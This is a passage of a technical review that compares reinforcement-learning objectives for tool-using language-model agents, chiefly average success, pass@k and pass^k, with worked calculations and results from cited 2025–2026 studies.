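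The last two columns of the table estimate pass^2 from the standard errors. A standard error across tasks reflects how much the success rate varies from task to task. Its square, multiplied by 507, is the variance of those success rates. Adding the square of the average success rate gives the average of p².

For Qwen3.8-27B before training, the variance is 0.1234 and the square of the average is 0.2673, for a total of 0.3907. This is the quick estimate of pass^2, which runs slightly high. The estimate without replacement is (20 × 0.3907 − 0.517)/19, or 0.384. After training, the same calculation gives 0.508. (For the untrained Qwen3.6-27B, the standard error comes from the published confidence interval.)

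The estimates suggest that the two larger models became more consistent. The chance that two attempts at the same task have different results is twice the difference between pass@1 and pass^2. This chance fell from about 27% to 20% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 24% to 20% for Qwen3.6-27B, but rose from about 7% to 11% for Qwen3.5-9B. The small model had failed almost every attempt before training, so succeeding more often made its results less consistent.

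### Success on every rollout during training

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked every-attempt success during training. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on all 165 τ-bench tasks, with eight rollouts per task. The models first went through a short period of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward.

Zhao and colleagues removed τ-bench's requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, because they found the requirement made correct tool use harder to learn. An agent could therefore earn the full reward without telling the customer all of those facts.

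For all three models, the share of tasks with eight successful rollouts rose during training, and the share with eight failures fell. The first share is pass^8 on the training tasks, and its rise shows that a simple outcome reward can make an agent more consistent on tasks it practises. The trend appears only in a chart, without exact values.

In one example, the model failed every rollout before training and none afterwards. The untrained model changed a shop order before the customer confirmed the details, and could not change it again when the customer asked for something else. The trained model listed the available products, explained the price differences and waited for confirmation.

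The models went through the same 165 tasks 25 times, so some of the improvement may be specific to those tasks. On τ2-bench's retail tasks, the largest model's average success rose from 58.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 67.3% after reinforcement learning. On airline tasks, it rose from 31.1% to 45.4%. It also rose from 19.3% to 28.3% on telecom tasks, which were not part of the reinforcement learning. These figures are averages over four runs, and the results tables do not include pass^k.

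A later comparison raises more doubt about how widely the gains apply. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) retested several trained agents alongside its own eight-billion-parameter model, which had received only supervised fine-tuning. The 32-billion-parameter MUA-RL model beat the smaller model on τ-bench, the source of MUA-RL's training tasks, but trailed it by at least 28 points on τ2-bench. MUA-RL may have learned behaviour suited to the older tasks. The gap could also reflect the strength of the smaller model's training data, especially in the telecoms domain, where Trajectory2Gym's method made its largest gains.

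### Other studies that report pass^k

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on τ-bench's airline tasks. They tested it four times on each of 50 τ2-bench tasks. The untrained model's average was 58.0%, but they do not give its pass^4, so their results cannot show how much training changed every-attempt success. They do allow a comparison between trained versions:

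| Training method | Average success (%) | pass^4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 54.0 | 30.0 |
| GRPO adapted to conversations, with an outcome reward | 68.0 | 44.0 |
| The adapted method, with calibrated rewards for individual turns | 69.5 | 53.0 |

Ordinary GRPO lowered the model's average score. The two adapted versions had similar average scores, but their pass^4 differed by nine points. A training method can therefore improve consistency more than its average score suggests.

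The evidence for that difference is weak. With 50 tasks, nine points is fewer than five tasks. A score of 53.0% would mean that the model passed 26.5 tasks every time, which is impossible in a single evaluation of 50 tasks. The score may be an average over more than one evaluation, but Modecrua and colleagues describe only one. The training runs also differed in length, so the reward was not the only thing that changed.

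*User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (Cho, Jeong and Park, 2026) reports higher pass^k in all three τ2-bench domains after supervised fine-tuning. The study did not use reinforcement learning, so its results are not evidence about outcome rewards. The models learned from generated conversations in which a simulated customer asks for one or two things at a time and responds to the agent's work.

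Average scores rose most in the telecoms domain, where a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 22.8% to 42.1%. In the shop domain, it improved only from 54.4% to 57.8%. The pass^k results appear only in a chart. Some of the training conversations drew on τ2-bench's own databases, which may have made the test easier.

### Whether pass^k rises as fast as the average

SENTINEL and Thinkingbox provide five comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows the increase in percentage points. The Thinkingbox figures for repeated success are the pass^2 estimates calculated above.

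| Training run | Increase in average success | Increase in repeated success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general tasks | 2.6 | 4.2 over three attempts |
| Qwen3-4B, SENTINEL | 8.5 | 8.0 over three attempts |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Thinkingbox | 9.1 | About 12 over two attempts |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Thinkingbox | 20.2 | About 22 over two attempts |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Thinkingbox | 7.7 | About 6 over two attempts |

Reinforcement learning improved every-attempt success as well as the average. Over two or three attempts, pass^k rose by about as many points as the average, and sometimes by more. Because pass^k started lower, it grew by a larger proportion in all five runs. But training did not close the gap between pass^k and the average. With SENTINEL, pass^3 was 23.2 points below the average before training and 23.7 points below it afterward.

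How much pass^k rises depends on which tasks improve. If the success rate on one task goes from 0.2 to 0.5, its contribution to the average rises by 0.3, but its contribution to pass^3 rises by only about 0.12. If the rate goes from 0.7 to 1, the increases are 0.3 and about 0.66. Qwen3.5-9B began with very low success rates on most tasks, which helps explain why its pass^2 rose by fewer points than its average.

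The difference grows with more attempts. Raising a task's success rate from 0.2 to 0.5 adds almost nothing to pass^20, while raising it from 0.7 to 1 adds nearly as much as a single task can. Training could therefore raise pass^2 or pass^3 substantially and have little effect on pass^20.

Pass^2 also cannot replace the missing results over twenty attempts. On Thinkingbox-Bench, the same calculation from standard errors gives a pass^2 of about 56% for GPT-5.4 and about 55% for GPT-6 Astra, but their pass^20 scores are 30.62% and 46.89%, respectively. The trained Qwen3.8-27B has a pass^2 of about 51%, so its pass^20 could fall anywhere in a wide range.

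## What a reward for average success does with a task the agent usually passes

Raising pass^20 depends largely on eliminating the last few failures on tasks an agent already handles well. A reward for average success gives those failures little weight, because each one lowers the average only slightly.

Suppose training has brought the agent's success rate on the earlier refund request to p = 0.95. The agent correctly refuses on 19 attempts in 20 and wrongly issues the refund on the other. The agent's average score on this task can rise by at most 0.05. Its pass^8, the probability that all eight attempts succeed, is 0.66 and can still rise by 0.34.

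### How strongly each objective acts on the task

Training changes a model in small steps, and the gradient measures how much a small step improves the objective. The calculations below use a simplified model in which one number, the logit θ, sets the success rate on one task to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a logit of 2.94 gives p = 0.95. The results come from this simplified model, not from experiments on real language models, which have billions of parameters shared across all their tasks.

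The gradient of average success p with respect to θ is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the gradient of pass^k, which equals p^k, is k·p^(k−1) times that, or k·p^k·(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, the gradient is 0.25 for average success and 0.016 for pass^8. At p = 0.95, it is 0.048 for average success and 0.265 for pass^8. Training on average success would act about five times as strongly on a task the agent passes half the time as on the refund request, while training on pass^8 would act 17 times as strongly on the refund request.

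For a single task, any change that raises p also raises p^k. The gradient of p^k is the gradient of p multiplied by k·p^(k−1). For k = 8, this factor is 0.06 at p = 0.5, reaches 1 at about p = 0.74, and is 5.6 at p = 0.95. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding factor for pass@k as k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is large for tasks the model rarely solves.

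The next table shows how much training each improvement would take if θ moved in proportion to the gradient. The units are arbitrary but the same for both objectives.

| Rise in success rate | Training on average success | Training on pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 6.5 | About 10,300 |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 25 | 27 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 83 | 12 |

With average success as the objective, raising the success rate from 0.95 to 0.99 takes more than three times as long as raising it from 0.5 to 0.95. With pass^8, the probability that eight attempts all succeed, it takes less than half as long as the rise from 0.5 to 0.95. But pass^8 would be a poor objective for a weak agent, because it gives almost no gradient on a task the agent passes one time in five.

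### What GRPO does with the same task

GRPO does not exactly follow the gradient of average success, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive that if c of the G rollouts in a group succeed, the update moves the model away from the average failed rollout and towards the average successful one. The size of this move is proportional to the standard deviation, √(c(G − c))/G. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the size of its move is proportional to the square of the standard deviation.

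In very large groups, the expected update in the one-logit model is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.218 at p = 0.95. The update for the task at p = 0.5 is then 2.3 times as large as the one for the refund request, compared with 5.3 times without the division. Groups in practice are smaller, and many groups for the refund request contain no failure. With eight rollouts, Bay and Yearick's formula gives expected updates of 0.464 and 0.117, a ratio of about four.

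The table below extends the calculation to other success rates. Changing the learning rate would rescale every update in a column, so the useful comparison is between rows in the same column.

| p | Average success | pass^8 | GRPO, groups of eight | Chance that a group of eight is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.00002 | 0.337 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.464 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.268 | 0.337 | 17% |
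| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.344 | 0.209 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.265 | 0.117 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 92% |

Like the gradient of average success, GRPO's updates are largest at p = 0.5 and shrink on either side. Dividing by the spread favours tasks the agent nearly always passes and tasks it nearly always fails by the same amount.

The last column comes from p^G + (1 − p)^G, the chance that a group is silent. A silent group is one whose G rollouts all succeed or all fail, which gives GRPO no training signal. At p = 0.95 and G = 8, about two in three groups are silent because all eight rollouts succeed.

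The refund request has a small gradient because failures are rare, which is also why most groups are silent. The silent groups add no further disadvantage, because the expected update already includes them. In the version without the division, that update is (G − 1)/G times p(1 − p).

### When a rare failure appears

At p = 0.95, 28% of groups of eight contain exactly one failure. That failure has an advantage of −2.65, while each of the seven successes has an advantage of 0.38. In a group of 16 with one failure, the failure's advantage would be −3.87. So GRPO does penalise the occasional wrong refund, and the penalty is larger when such refunds are rarer within a group.

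Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in a real model in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on competition mathematics. Before training and at two later checkpoints, they tested the model on 100 validation questions at each of five difficulty levels, sampling 20 answers per question. As accuracy rose, most advantages shrank towards zero, while errors became rarer but had large negative advantages.

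Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why these penalties do not quickly remove the last errors. The errors seldom appear, and GRPO limits each update through clipping. Once the probability of a token in a failed rollout has dropped below a set fraction of its starting value, GRPO stops pushing it down. Clipping cannot affect the first update on a batch, because no probability has changed yet, so it matters less when training makes only one update per batch.

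### Why training recipes discard solved tasks

Generating rollouts takes a lot of computing time, and a group whose rollouts all get the same reward uses that time without changing the model. DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, discards groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, then samples more until the batch is full of mixed groups. Discarding these groups loses no information under GRPO, and the refund request can return in a later batch, where a rollout may fail.

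The success-rate limits in the Thinkingbox runs would have excluded the entire refund task from the training set, so training would never have penalized its occasional failures. Any improvement on such tasks had to carry over from training on harder ones.

Other methods keep these tasks but give them less weight. Zhou and colleagues' method, CoDaPO, multiplies a question's update by a measure of the model's confidence and by 1 − 4(d − ½)², where d is the share of failed rollouts. The second factor is 1 when half the rollouts fail, 0.44 when one in eight fails, and 0 when none does. With the same amount of training, CoDaPO averaged 41.30% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, versus 39.08% for GRPO.

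*DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running average of the model's success rate on each problem and uses the formula for silent groups to decide when a problem counts as easy. With eight rollouts, for example, half of all groups are silent at a success rate of about 0.92. DRIFT gives less weight to successful answers to easy problems but still trains the model to correct failed ones. On a tool-use test, Qwen3-8B reached 79.2% with DRIFT, 13.5 points more than with GRPO. DRIFT also changes several other parts of training, so the lower weight on easy problems may explain little of this gain.

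These methods shift effort from nearly solved tasks to those where average accuracy can rise fastest. For pass^k, the calculation above favours putting more effort into the nearly solved tasks, at least until p is very close to 1.

### How many groups are silent in practice

Bay and Yearick applied their formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with published success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts each. With eight rollouts per problem, the formula predicts that 44% of groups would be silent. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula fits this dataset well. Larger groups reduce the share that are silent, but it is still 17% with 64 rollouts. The model solved 7.2% of the problems on every recorded attempt and 4.0% on none.

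A group may be silent because the task is too hard, not because it is nearly solved. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics problems with four rollouts per problem. Of the 800 groups they recorded in one training run, 69.25% were silent. All four rollouts failed in 54.75% of all groups and succeeded in 14.50%.

Averaged over seven runs, accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4% with groups of four but reached 81.7% with groups of eight, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways, such as the maximum length of an answer. In a separate test that sampled answers of up to 512 tokens, the untrained model already had a pass@1 of 81.4%, so much of the improvement in the main test may have come from the model adapting to that test's answer length or format.

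Nie and colleagues also tried a fixed advantage of +1 for every success and −1 for every failure, so that every group provides a training signal. With groups of four, accuracy rose to 73.8%. But on a harder mathematics test with groups of eight, the fixed advantage did slightly worse than the usual one (29.3% versus 32.3%).

Giving the silent groups a fixed advantage still trains the agent for average success, not for success on every attempt. The expected update is twice the gradient of average success, so the balance between tasks stays the same. At p = 0.95, groups in which every attempt succeeds now reinforce what the agent did, but the task's gradient is still one fifth as large as that of a task at p = 0.5.

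### A trade-off between two tasks

The two objectives can favour different agents when improving one task makes another worse. Suppose the airline agent always handles the refund request correctly but changes flights correctly only half the time. Further training makes it more willing to alter bookings, so it changes flights correctly more often but also issues some refunds it should refuse.

| | Refund request | Flight change | Average success | Average pass^8 |
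|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| After | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

In this calculation, average success rises by five points while pass^8 falls by two thirds. The change would increase a reward based on average success, but the airline could no longer safely leave any of the tasks to the agent.

The same conflict can arise in a single small update. Suppose the agent passes the refund request with probability 0.95 and the flight change with probability 0.5, and an update lowers the refund logit by as much as it raises the flight-change logit. Average success rises, because the same change in logit moves the success probability more at 0.5 than at 0.95, but pass^8 falls. Average success would still rise slightly if the refund logit fell five times as far as the flight-change logit rose.

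### When the two objectives have the same best solution

If the agent can reach p = 1 on every task, average success and pass^k have the same optimum, since both equal 1 for an agent that never fails. Each objective also rewards every step towards that point. Bay and Yearick note the same of GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which weight tasks differently but would both end with every problem solved. The choice of objective then affects only how training gets there. It can change the final agent if training stops early, if improving on one task makes the agent worse at another, or if some errors are unavoidable.

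Training may stop while the agent is still far from perfect, and Bay and Yearick's simulation shows how much the weighting can matter by then. They simulated 6,000 problems, each with its own logit and a starting success rate drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. The simulation did not involve a language model, and the separate logits meant that the problems could not interfere with one another.

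Unavoidable errors do not necessarily make the two objectives favour different behaviour. If a lost connection ruins 5% of attempts whatever the agent does, both scores fall but the best behaviour stays the same. The objectives can favour different behaviour when the agent cannot tell two tasks apart. Suppose two customers send the same ambiguous request but want different results, and the agent cannot ask which is meant. If it chooses the first reading with probability q, its success rates on the two tasks are q and 1 − q, so the average is 0.5 for any q. Pass^8 is 0.5 if the agent always chooses the same reading and 0.004 if it chooses between them with equal probability.

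If the two requests are equally common, an average reward gives the agent no reason to settle on one reading. If one request is more common, always choosing the reading that matches it gives both the best average and the best pass^8.

### Evidence that tasks compete during training

A model uses the same parameters for all its tasks, so an update that helps one can harm another. *Ray Interference* (2019) describes how this conflict can stall reinforcement learning when the model also generates its own training data. As the model improves on some tasks, it generates fewer useful examples of the tasks it has not learned, and progress on those may stop for a long time.

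Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics. They defined a problem as hard if the model failed all 128 attempts. In a small experiment, they trained the model on one hard problem, either alone or with one easier problem. Adding an unrelated easier problem greatly slowed learning of the hard one, while adding a closely related problem slightly sped it up. The two easier problems had similar starting success rates, so dividing training between two problems does not fully explain the slowdown.

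They then trained the model on 256 hard problems, either alone or together with problems it could already solve some of the time. The table gives average success rates after training. AIME 2025 is a separate mathematics competition.

| Training problems | Hard problems (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.55 | 49.58 |
| Hard and 256 easier | 8.22 | 57.19 |
| Hard and about 1,000 easier | 2.24 | 61.88 |

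Adding easier problems improved the competition score but sharply reduced success on the hard problems. This may be partly because the hard problems then made up a smaller share of the training set. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports similar interference, in which problems the model can already solve receive most of the learning signal and the model becomes less confident in correct solutions to other problems.

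This competition favored the easier problems over the hard ones, the opposite of the refund example, where the worry about pass^k is that a nearly solved task will lose out. The easier problems in *POPE* also started at success rates of about 30% or 60%, where the gradient of average success is large, so the results are weak evidence about a task at 95%. If anything, this kind of interference would leave an agent with some tasks it does well and others it cannot do, which would make its pass^k fairly high for its average success rate.

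The competition was also partly avoidable. When Qu and colleagues added versions of the hard problems that included the beginning of a written solution, success on the original hard problems rose from 2.24% to 13.98%, even with the 1,000 easier problems still in the training set, and the AIME score stayed at about 62%. The model had the capacity to learn both sets, but was held back mainly because it seldom found a correct answer to a hard problem by itself.

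In evidence closer to the refund example, Barakat and colleagues compared gradients for problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time with those for problems it solved more than 85% of the time. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, updates that would help with the hard problems tended to lower average success over the whole set, which was mostly easy problems. They computed these gradients only for the model's final hidden layer.

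Barakat and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, to maximise pass@8, which puts more weight on problems the model rarely solves. Over five runs, pass@8 on unseen problems rose by 1.65 points while average success fell by 2.40 points. Changing the weight on different tasks can therefore lower average success when the tasks share a model. They did not measure pass^8, so it is unclear whether the losses were on problems the model had previously solved every time.

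## Training objectives that weight consistent success

If rewarding average success does little about an agent's last few failures, an objective that gives those failures more weight should help. Most published work on new objectives instead trains models to maximise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which shifts effort towards tasks the model rarely solves. According to *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025), the motive is that users often look through several answers for a correct one.

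These experiments are still useful for pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because they show whether a new objective changes what a model becomes good at, and because their formulas can be reversed.

### Training on pass@k

*RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) weights each correct rollout in a group of n by the chance that k−1 rollouts, drawn at random from the other n−1, all failed. If c of the n rollouts succeed, this weight is C(n−c,k−1)/C(n−1,k−1), so a success counts most when all the other rollouts fail. Averaged over many groups, the weight is (1−p)^(k−1), where p is the probability that a rollout succeeds. The gradient of pass@k contains the same factor, multiplied by k.

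A simpler method would reward all k rollouts in a set whenever one of them succeeds. Zhang, Gao and colleagues call the result "hitchhiking", because the failed rollouts benefit from the successful one.

In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B with different values of k and tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the results for Gemma in per cent. The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated from its scores. For a task with success rate p, pass@2 is 2p − p² and pass^2 is p². These add up to 2p, so their averages across all tasks add up to twice the average success rate.

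| Training objective | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 | pass^2 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 22.24 | 25.35 | 37.08 | 19.1 |
| pass@2 | 21.46 | 28.61 | 39.59 | 14.3 |
| pass@4 | 21.25 | 27.15 | 41.71 | 15.4 |
| pass@8 | 20.69 | 26.78 | 42.62 | 14.6 |

Both models scored highest at a given k when trained on that k. Training Gemma on pass@8 instead of average success lowered its average by only about 1.6 points but its pass^2 by about 4.5. For Llama, the same calculation gives a fall in pass^2 from 50.5% to 45.1%.

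Walder and Karkhanis give error margins of 0.5 to 0.7 points for the scores used in these calculations, which are unlikely to explain falls this large. The Llama figures are less certain because one row cannot be exactly right. An extra attempt can never add more than the one before it. After training on average success, Llama's score rises by 0.67 points from one attempt to two, so the next two attempts could add at most 1.34 points, but the reported rise is 1.87.

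After ordinary training, both models were already quite consistent. Gemma's pass^2 was 86% of its average, and Llama's was almost equal to its average. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. To raise its success rate on a task from 0.9 to 1, a model may only need to concentrate probability on solutions it already produces, while a task it almost never solves may require a new strategy. If so, average-reward training removes the last failures more easily than the one-logit calculation in the previous section suggests. This may not hold for agents that serve customers, because a customer can phrase the same request differently each time, while a mathematics problem has fixed wording.

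### Reversing the weights for pass^k

For pass^k, a success should count most when the other attempts also succeeded. In a group of n rollouts with c correct, each correct rollout therefore gets a weight of C(c−1,k−1)/C(n−1,k−1), the chance that k−1 rollouts drawn from the other n−1 all succeeded. The average of this weight over many groups is p^(k−1), where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Multiplying the gradient of average success by k·p^(k−1) gives the gradient of pass^k.

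With eight rollouts and k = 4, the denominator is C(7,3) = 35. If seven rollouts succeed, there are six other successes for each successful rollout, so its weight is C(6,3)/35 = 20/35, or 0.57. If four succeed, each successful rollout has a weight of C(3,3)/35 = 1/35, or 0.03.

| Successes out of eight | Weight of a success for pass@4 | Weight of a success for pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
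| 2 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.00 |

These weights alone would make a poor training signal. When all eight rollouts succeed, each receives a weight of 1, although there is no failure to compare them with. When seven succeed, the failed rollout receives 0, so nothing directly discourages it. The updates still average to the correct gradient over many groups, but each one is very noisy.

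A baseline reduces the noise by comparing each rollout with the others. Walder and Karkhanis warn against simply subtracting the mean weight of the group. Each weight depends on every rollout, so this would bias the update. A safe alternative is to multiply two quantities that depend only on the other rollouts, apart from the rollout's own reward:

1. the chance that k−1 of the other rollouts, drawn at random, all succeeded
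2. the rollout's own reward minus the average reward of the others.

If seven of eight rollouts succeed, the failure now has an advantage of −1.00 and each success has +0.08. If four succeed, each failure has −0.07 and each success has +0.02. The failure in the first group therefore receives about 15 times the penalty of a failure in the second, compared with 2.65 times under GRPO. A group of eight successes again provides no training signal.

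The advantages in this scheme do not average to zero, which can make training less stable. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator that corrects the corresponding problem for max@k, the version of pass@k for rewards other than 0 and 1.

### Why pass^k suits late training

The objective gives almost no training signal on hard tasks. With eight rollouts and k = 4, a group needs at least three successes for any rollout to have a nonzero advantage. If each rollout has a 5% chance of success, only 0.6% of groups have that many. GRPO needs only one success and one failure, which 34% of groups contain.

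A penalty for moving away from the reference model can make this worse. Matrenok and colleagues prove that maximising pass@k with such a penalty has the same solution as maximising average success with a penalty whose strength varies by task. The effective strength is β/(k(1−p)^(k−1)), where β is the original strength and p is the success rate at the solution. The penalty is therefore strong on tasks the model handles well, which keeps the model close to its starting behaviour there, and weak on hard tasks.

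For pass^k, the corresponding strength is β/(k·p^(k−1)), so the penalty is strongest on hard tasks. Suppose the reference model passes a task 20% of the time, k is 8 and β is 0.1. In a calculation for this task alone, training on average success raises p above 0.999. The optimal p for pass^8 is also close to 1, but gradient training from p = 0.2 barely changes p because the penalty outweighs the tiny gain in p^8. Training would have to start above about p = 0.58 to reach the optimum.

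One answer is to train on average success first and switch to pass^k once the agent passes most tasks most of the time. For k = 4, pass^k gives a task more weight than average success does once the task's success rate p exceeds 0.63. Another answer is to raise k gradually. Pass^2 multiplies the gradient of average success by 2p, which is still 0.4 at p = 0.2.

Evidence on changing the objective during training is mixed. Walder and Karkhanis report that gradually changing k improved both pass@1 and pass@k. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) tried several schedules for a related setting that controls how strongly training favours the best results in a group, but none gave a higher pass@1 than a well-chosen fixed value. Neither study switched to pass^k.

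### Optimising several moments of failure

*Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) introduced Multi-Moment Policy Optimization (MMPO), which uses moments of each problem's failure probability, f = 1 − p. The kth moment is the average of fᵏ across problems, so the first moment is the average failure rate. Training on average success minimises the first moment, and training on pass@k minimises the kth. MMPO minimises the sum of the first T moments, with T = 4 in the main experiments.

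MMPO minimises the sum 1 + f + f² + f³ + f⁴, where f is the probability that an answer is wrong. This is the average number of tries someone makes if they sample answers until one is correct, stopping after five at most.

The next table shows how much each objective multiplies the gradient of average success on a task.

| p | Average success | pass@4 | MMPO, four moments | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
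| 0.2 | 1 | 2.05 | 6.57 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 3.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.55 | 2.05 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.0005 | 1.11 | 3.43 |

MMPO gives more weight to hard tasks, as pass@4 does, but still trains on easy ones. Barakat and colleagues found that training on pass@k can lower average success, which is partly why Zhang, Xie and colleagues designed MMPO this way.

The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight rollouts per problem and tested on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the average success rate (%) across the benchmarks. The pass@k run used k = 3, the best of the values tried.

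| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 33.9 | 45.0 |
| pass@3 | 34.1 | 45.9 |
| MMPO | 34.7 | 47.6 |

With MMPO, the larger model gained 2.6 points over GRPO and the smaller one only 0.8. Some benchmarks are small, and on the two AIME sets, which have 30 questions each, the 1.7B model did worse with MMPO than with GRPO. The researchers tested the models every 20 training steps and reported the best average, which makes all the trained models' scores somewhat too high. Using more than four moments substantially reduced performance, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating higher moments from eight rollouts. Pass^k training would have the same problem at large k.

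For the 4B model, MMPO's lead over GRPO grew from 2.6 points on a single attempt to 4.0 on pass@16. Zhang, Xie and colleagues do not report pass^k, and their pass@k scores are not enough to calculate it.

In theory, MMPO and pass^k rank equally accurate agents differently. Zhang, Xie and colleagues prove that among agents with the same average success rate, the one with more even success rates across problems scores best under MMPO. Of the two agents compared earlier, which both average 0.75, one passes every task at the same rate, and the other always passes some tasks and never passes the rest. The sum that MMPO minimises is 0.33 for the first agent and 1.00 for the second, so the first is better under MMPO, but the second scores much higher on pass^8.

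*RiskPO* (2025) describes another objective that favours problems with low success rates. The objective outperformed GRPO modestly on pass@1 and by more on pass@8 and pass@16, so these results too provide little evidence about success on every attempt.

MMPO's method could work in reverse by maximising p + p² + p³ + p⁴, the expected number of successes before the first failure, capped at four. This would multiply the gradient by 1.55 at p = 0.2 and by 9.04 at p = 0.95, favouring nearly solved tasks without losing the signal on hard ones. The MMPO experiments did not include this version.

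### Rewarding a safe fallback

Another approach is to reduce the harm done when an agent can't do a task. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, divide attempts into successes, errors and fallbacks. A fallback is a safe way to stop, such as undoing changes, saying "I don't know" or handing the task to someone else.

A natural reward gives 1 for a success, 0 for an error and some value c between them for a fallback. But if c is 0.4 and the agent succeeds on fewer than 40% of its attempts, the fallback earns more on average than trying. The agent may learn to take the fallback every time, after which it sees no successes and has almost no gradient pushing it to try again. In a maze with an easily reached safe square worth 0.4, agents trained with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, got stuck this way within a few training steps.

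Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) · log(probability of success) + c · log(1 − probability of error).

The first term falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, so the gradient remains large even if the agent almost always stops. The second term penalises only errors, not fallbacks. A larger c makes the agent more cautious.

In practice, the algorithm divides a credit of 1 − c among the successful rollouts and a credit of c among all rollouts without an error, then subtracts the group average. Suppose c = 0.5 and a group of eight has five successes, one fallback and two errors. The advantages are +0.06 for a success, −0.04 for the fallback and −0.13 for an error. If the group has no successes, three fallbacks and five errors, a fallback has +0.10 and an error −0.06. So the same fallback is discouraged on a task the agent usually passes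 and encouraged on one it cannot do. (These figures leave out a small smoothing constant.)

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with instructions that asked for five different levels of caution. On AIME problems, wrong answers fell from 79.1% when the model was told always to attempt an answer to 8.9% under the most cautious instruction, while correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. If the model did answer every problem when told to, its success rate fell from 20.9% to 17.8%, and it declined to answer about 73% of problems under the most cautious instruction. Both results come from the same trained model, so the comparison shows the effect of the instruction, not the effect of training a separate model on average reward.

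They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to play Minesweeper over several turns. Hitting a mine counts as an error, clearing every safe square as a success, and running out of turns without hitting a mine as a fallback. The table shows results on 500 new puzzles.

| Value of c | Success (%) | Fallback (%) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| 0.25 | 66.0 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 77.4 | 16.6 | 6.0 |
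| 0.75 | 73.6 | 20.8 | 5.6 |

At c = 0.5, the agent made fewer errors and won more games. Arora and colleagues suggest that caution kept it in winnable positions. However, success fell slightly at c = 0.25. The comparison run, with c = 0, maximised the logarithm of the success rate rather than the average reward.

Reducing errors does not necessarily raise the chance that an agent succeeds on every attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and makes a harmful error the other 20%. Training then turns nearly all the errors into fallbacks, leaving 80% success, 19% fallback and 1% error. The chance of eight attempts without an error rises from 17% to 92%, but the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) stays at 17%. An airline might greatly prefer the agent after this training, because staff could take over the unfinished requests. On a benchmark that accepts only one final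 database state, the agent's score would not improve.

Arora and colleagues report single-attempt rates, not pass^k, and did not test coding agents or agents on long tasks. The logarithm also gives most weight to tasks with a low success rate p. When the agent does not use the fallback, the objective multiplies a task's gradient by 1/p, which is 20 at p = 0.05 and 1.05 at p = 0.95. Training on pass^k would instead give more weight to tasks with high success rates.

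### Penalising variation

A penalty on the variance of the reward is the same for an agent that always fails as for one that always succeeds. With rewards of 1 and 0, the variance on a task is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of success, and this is zero in both cases.

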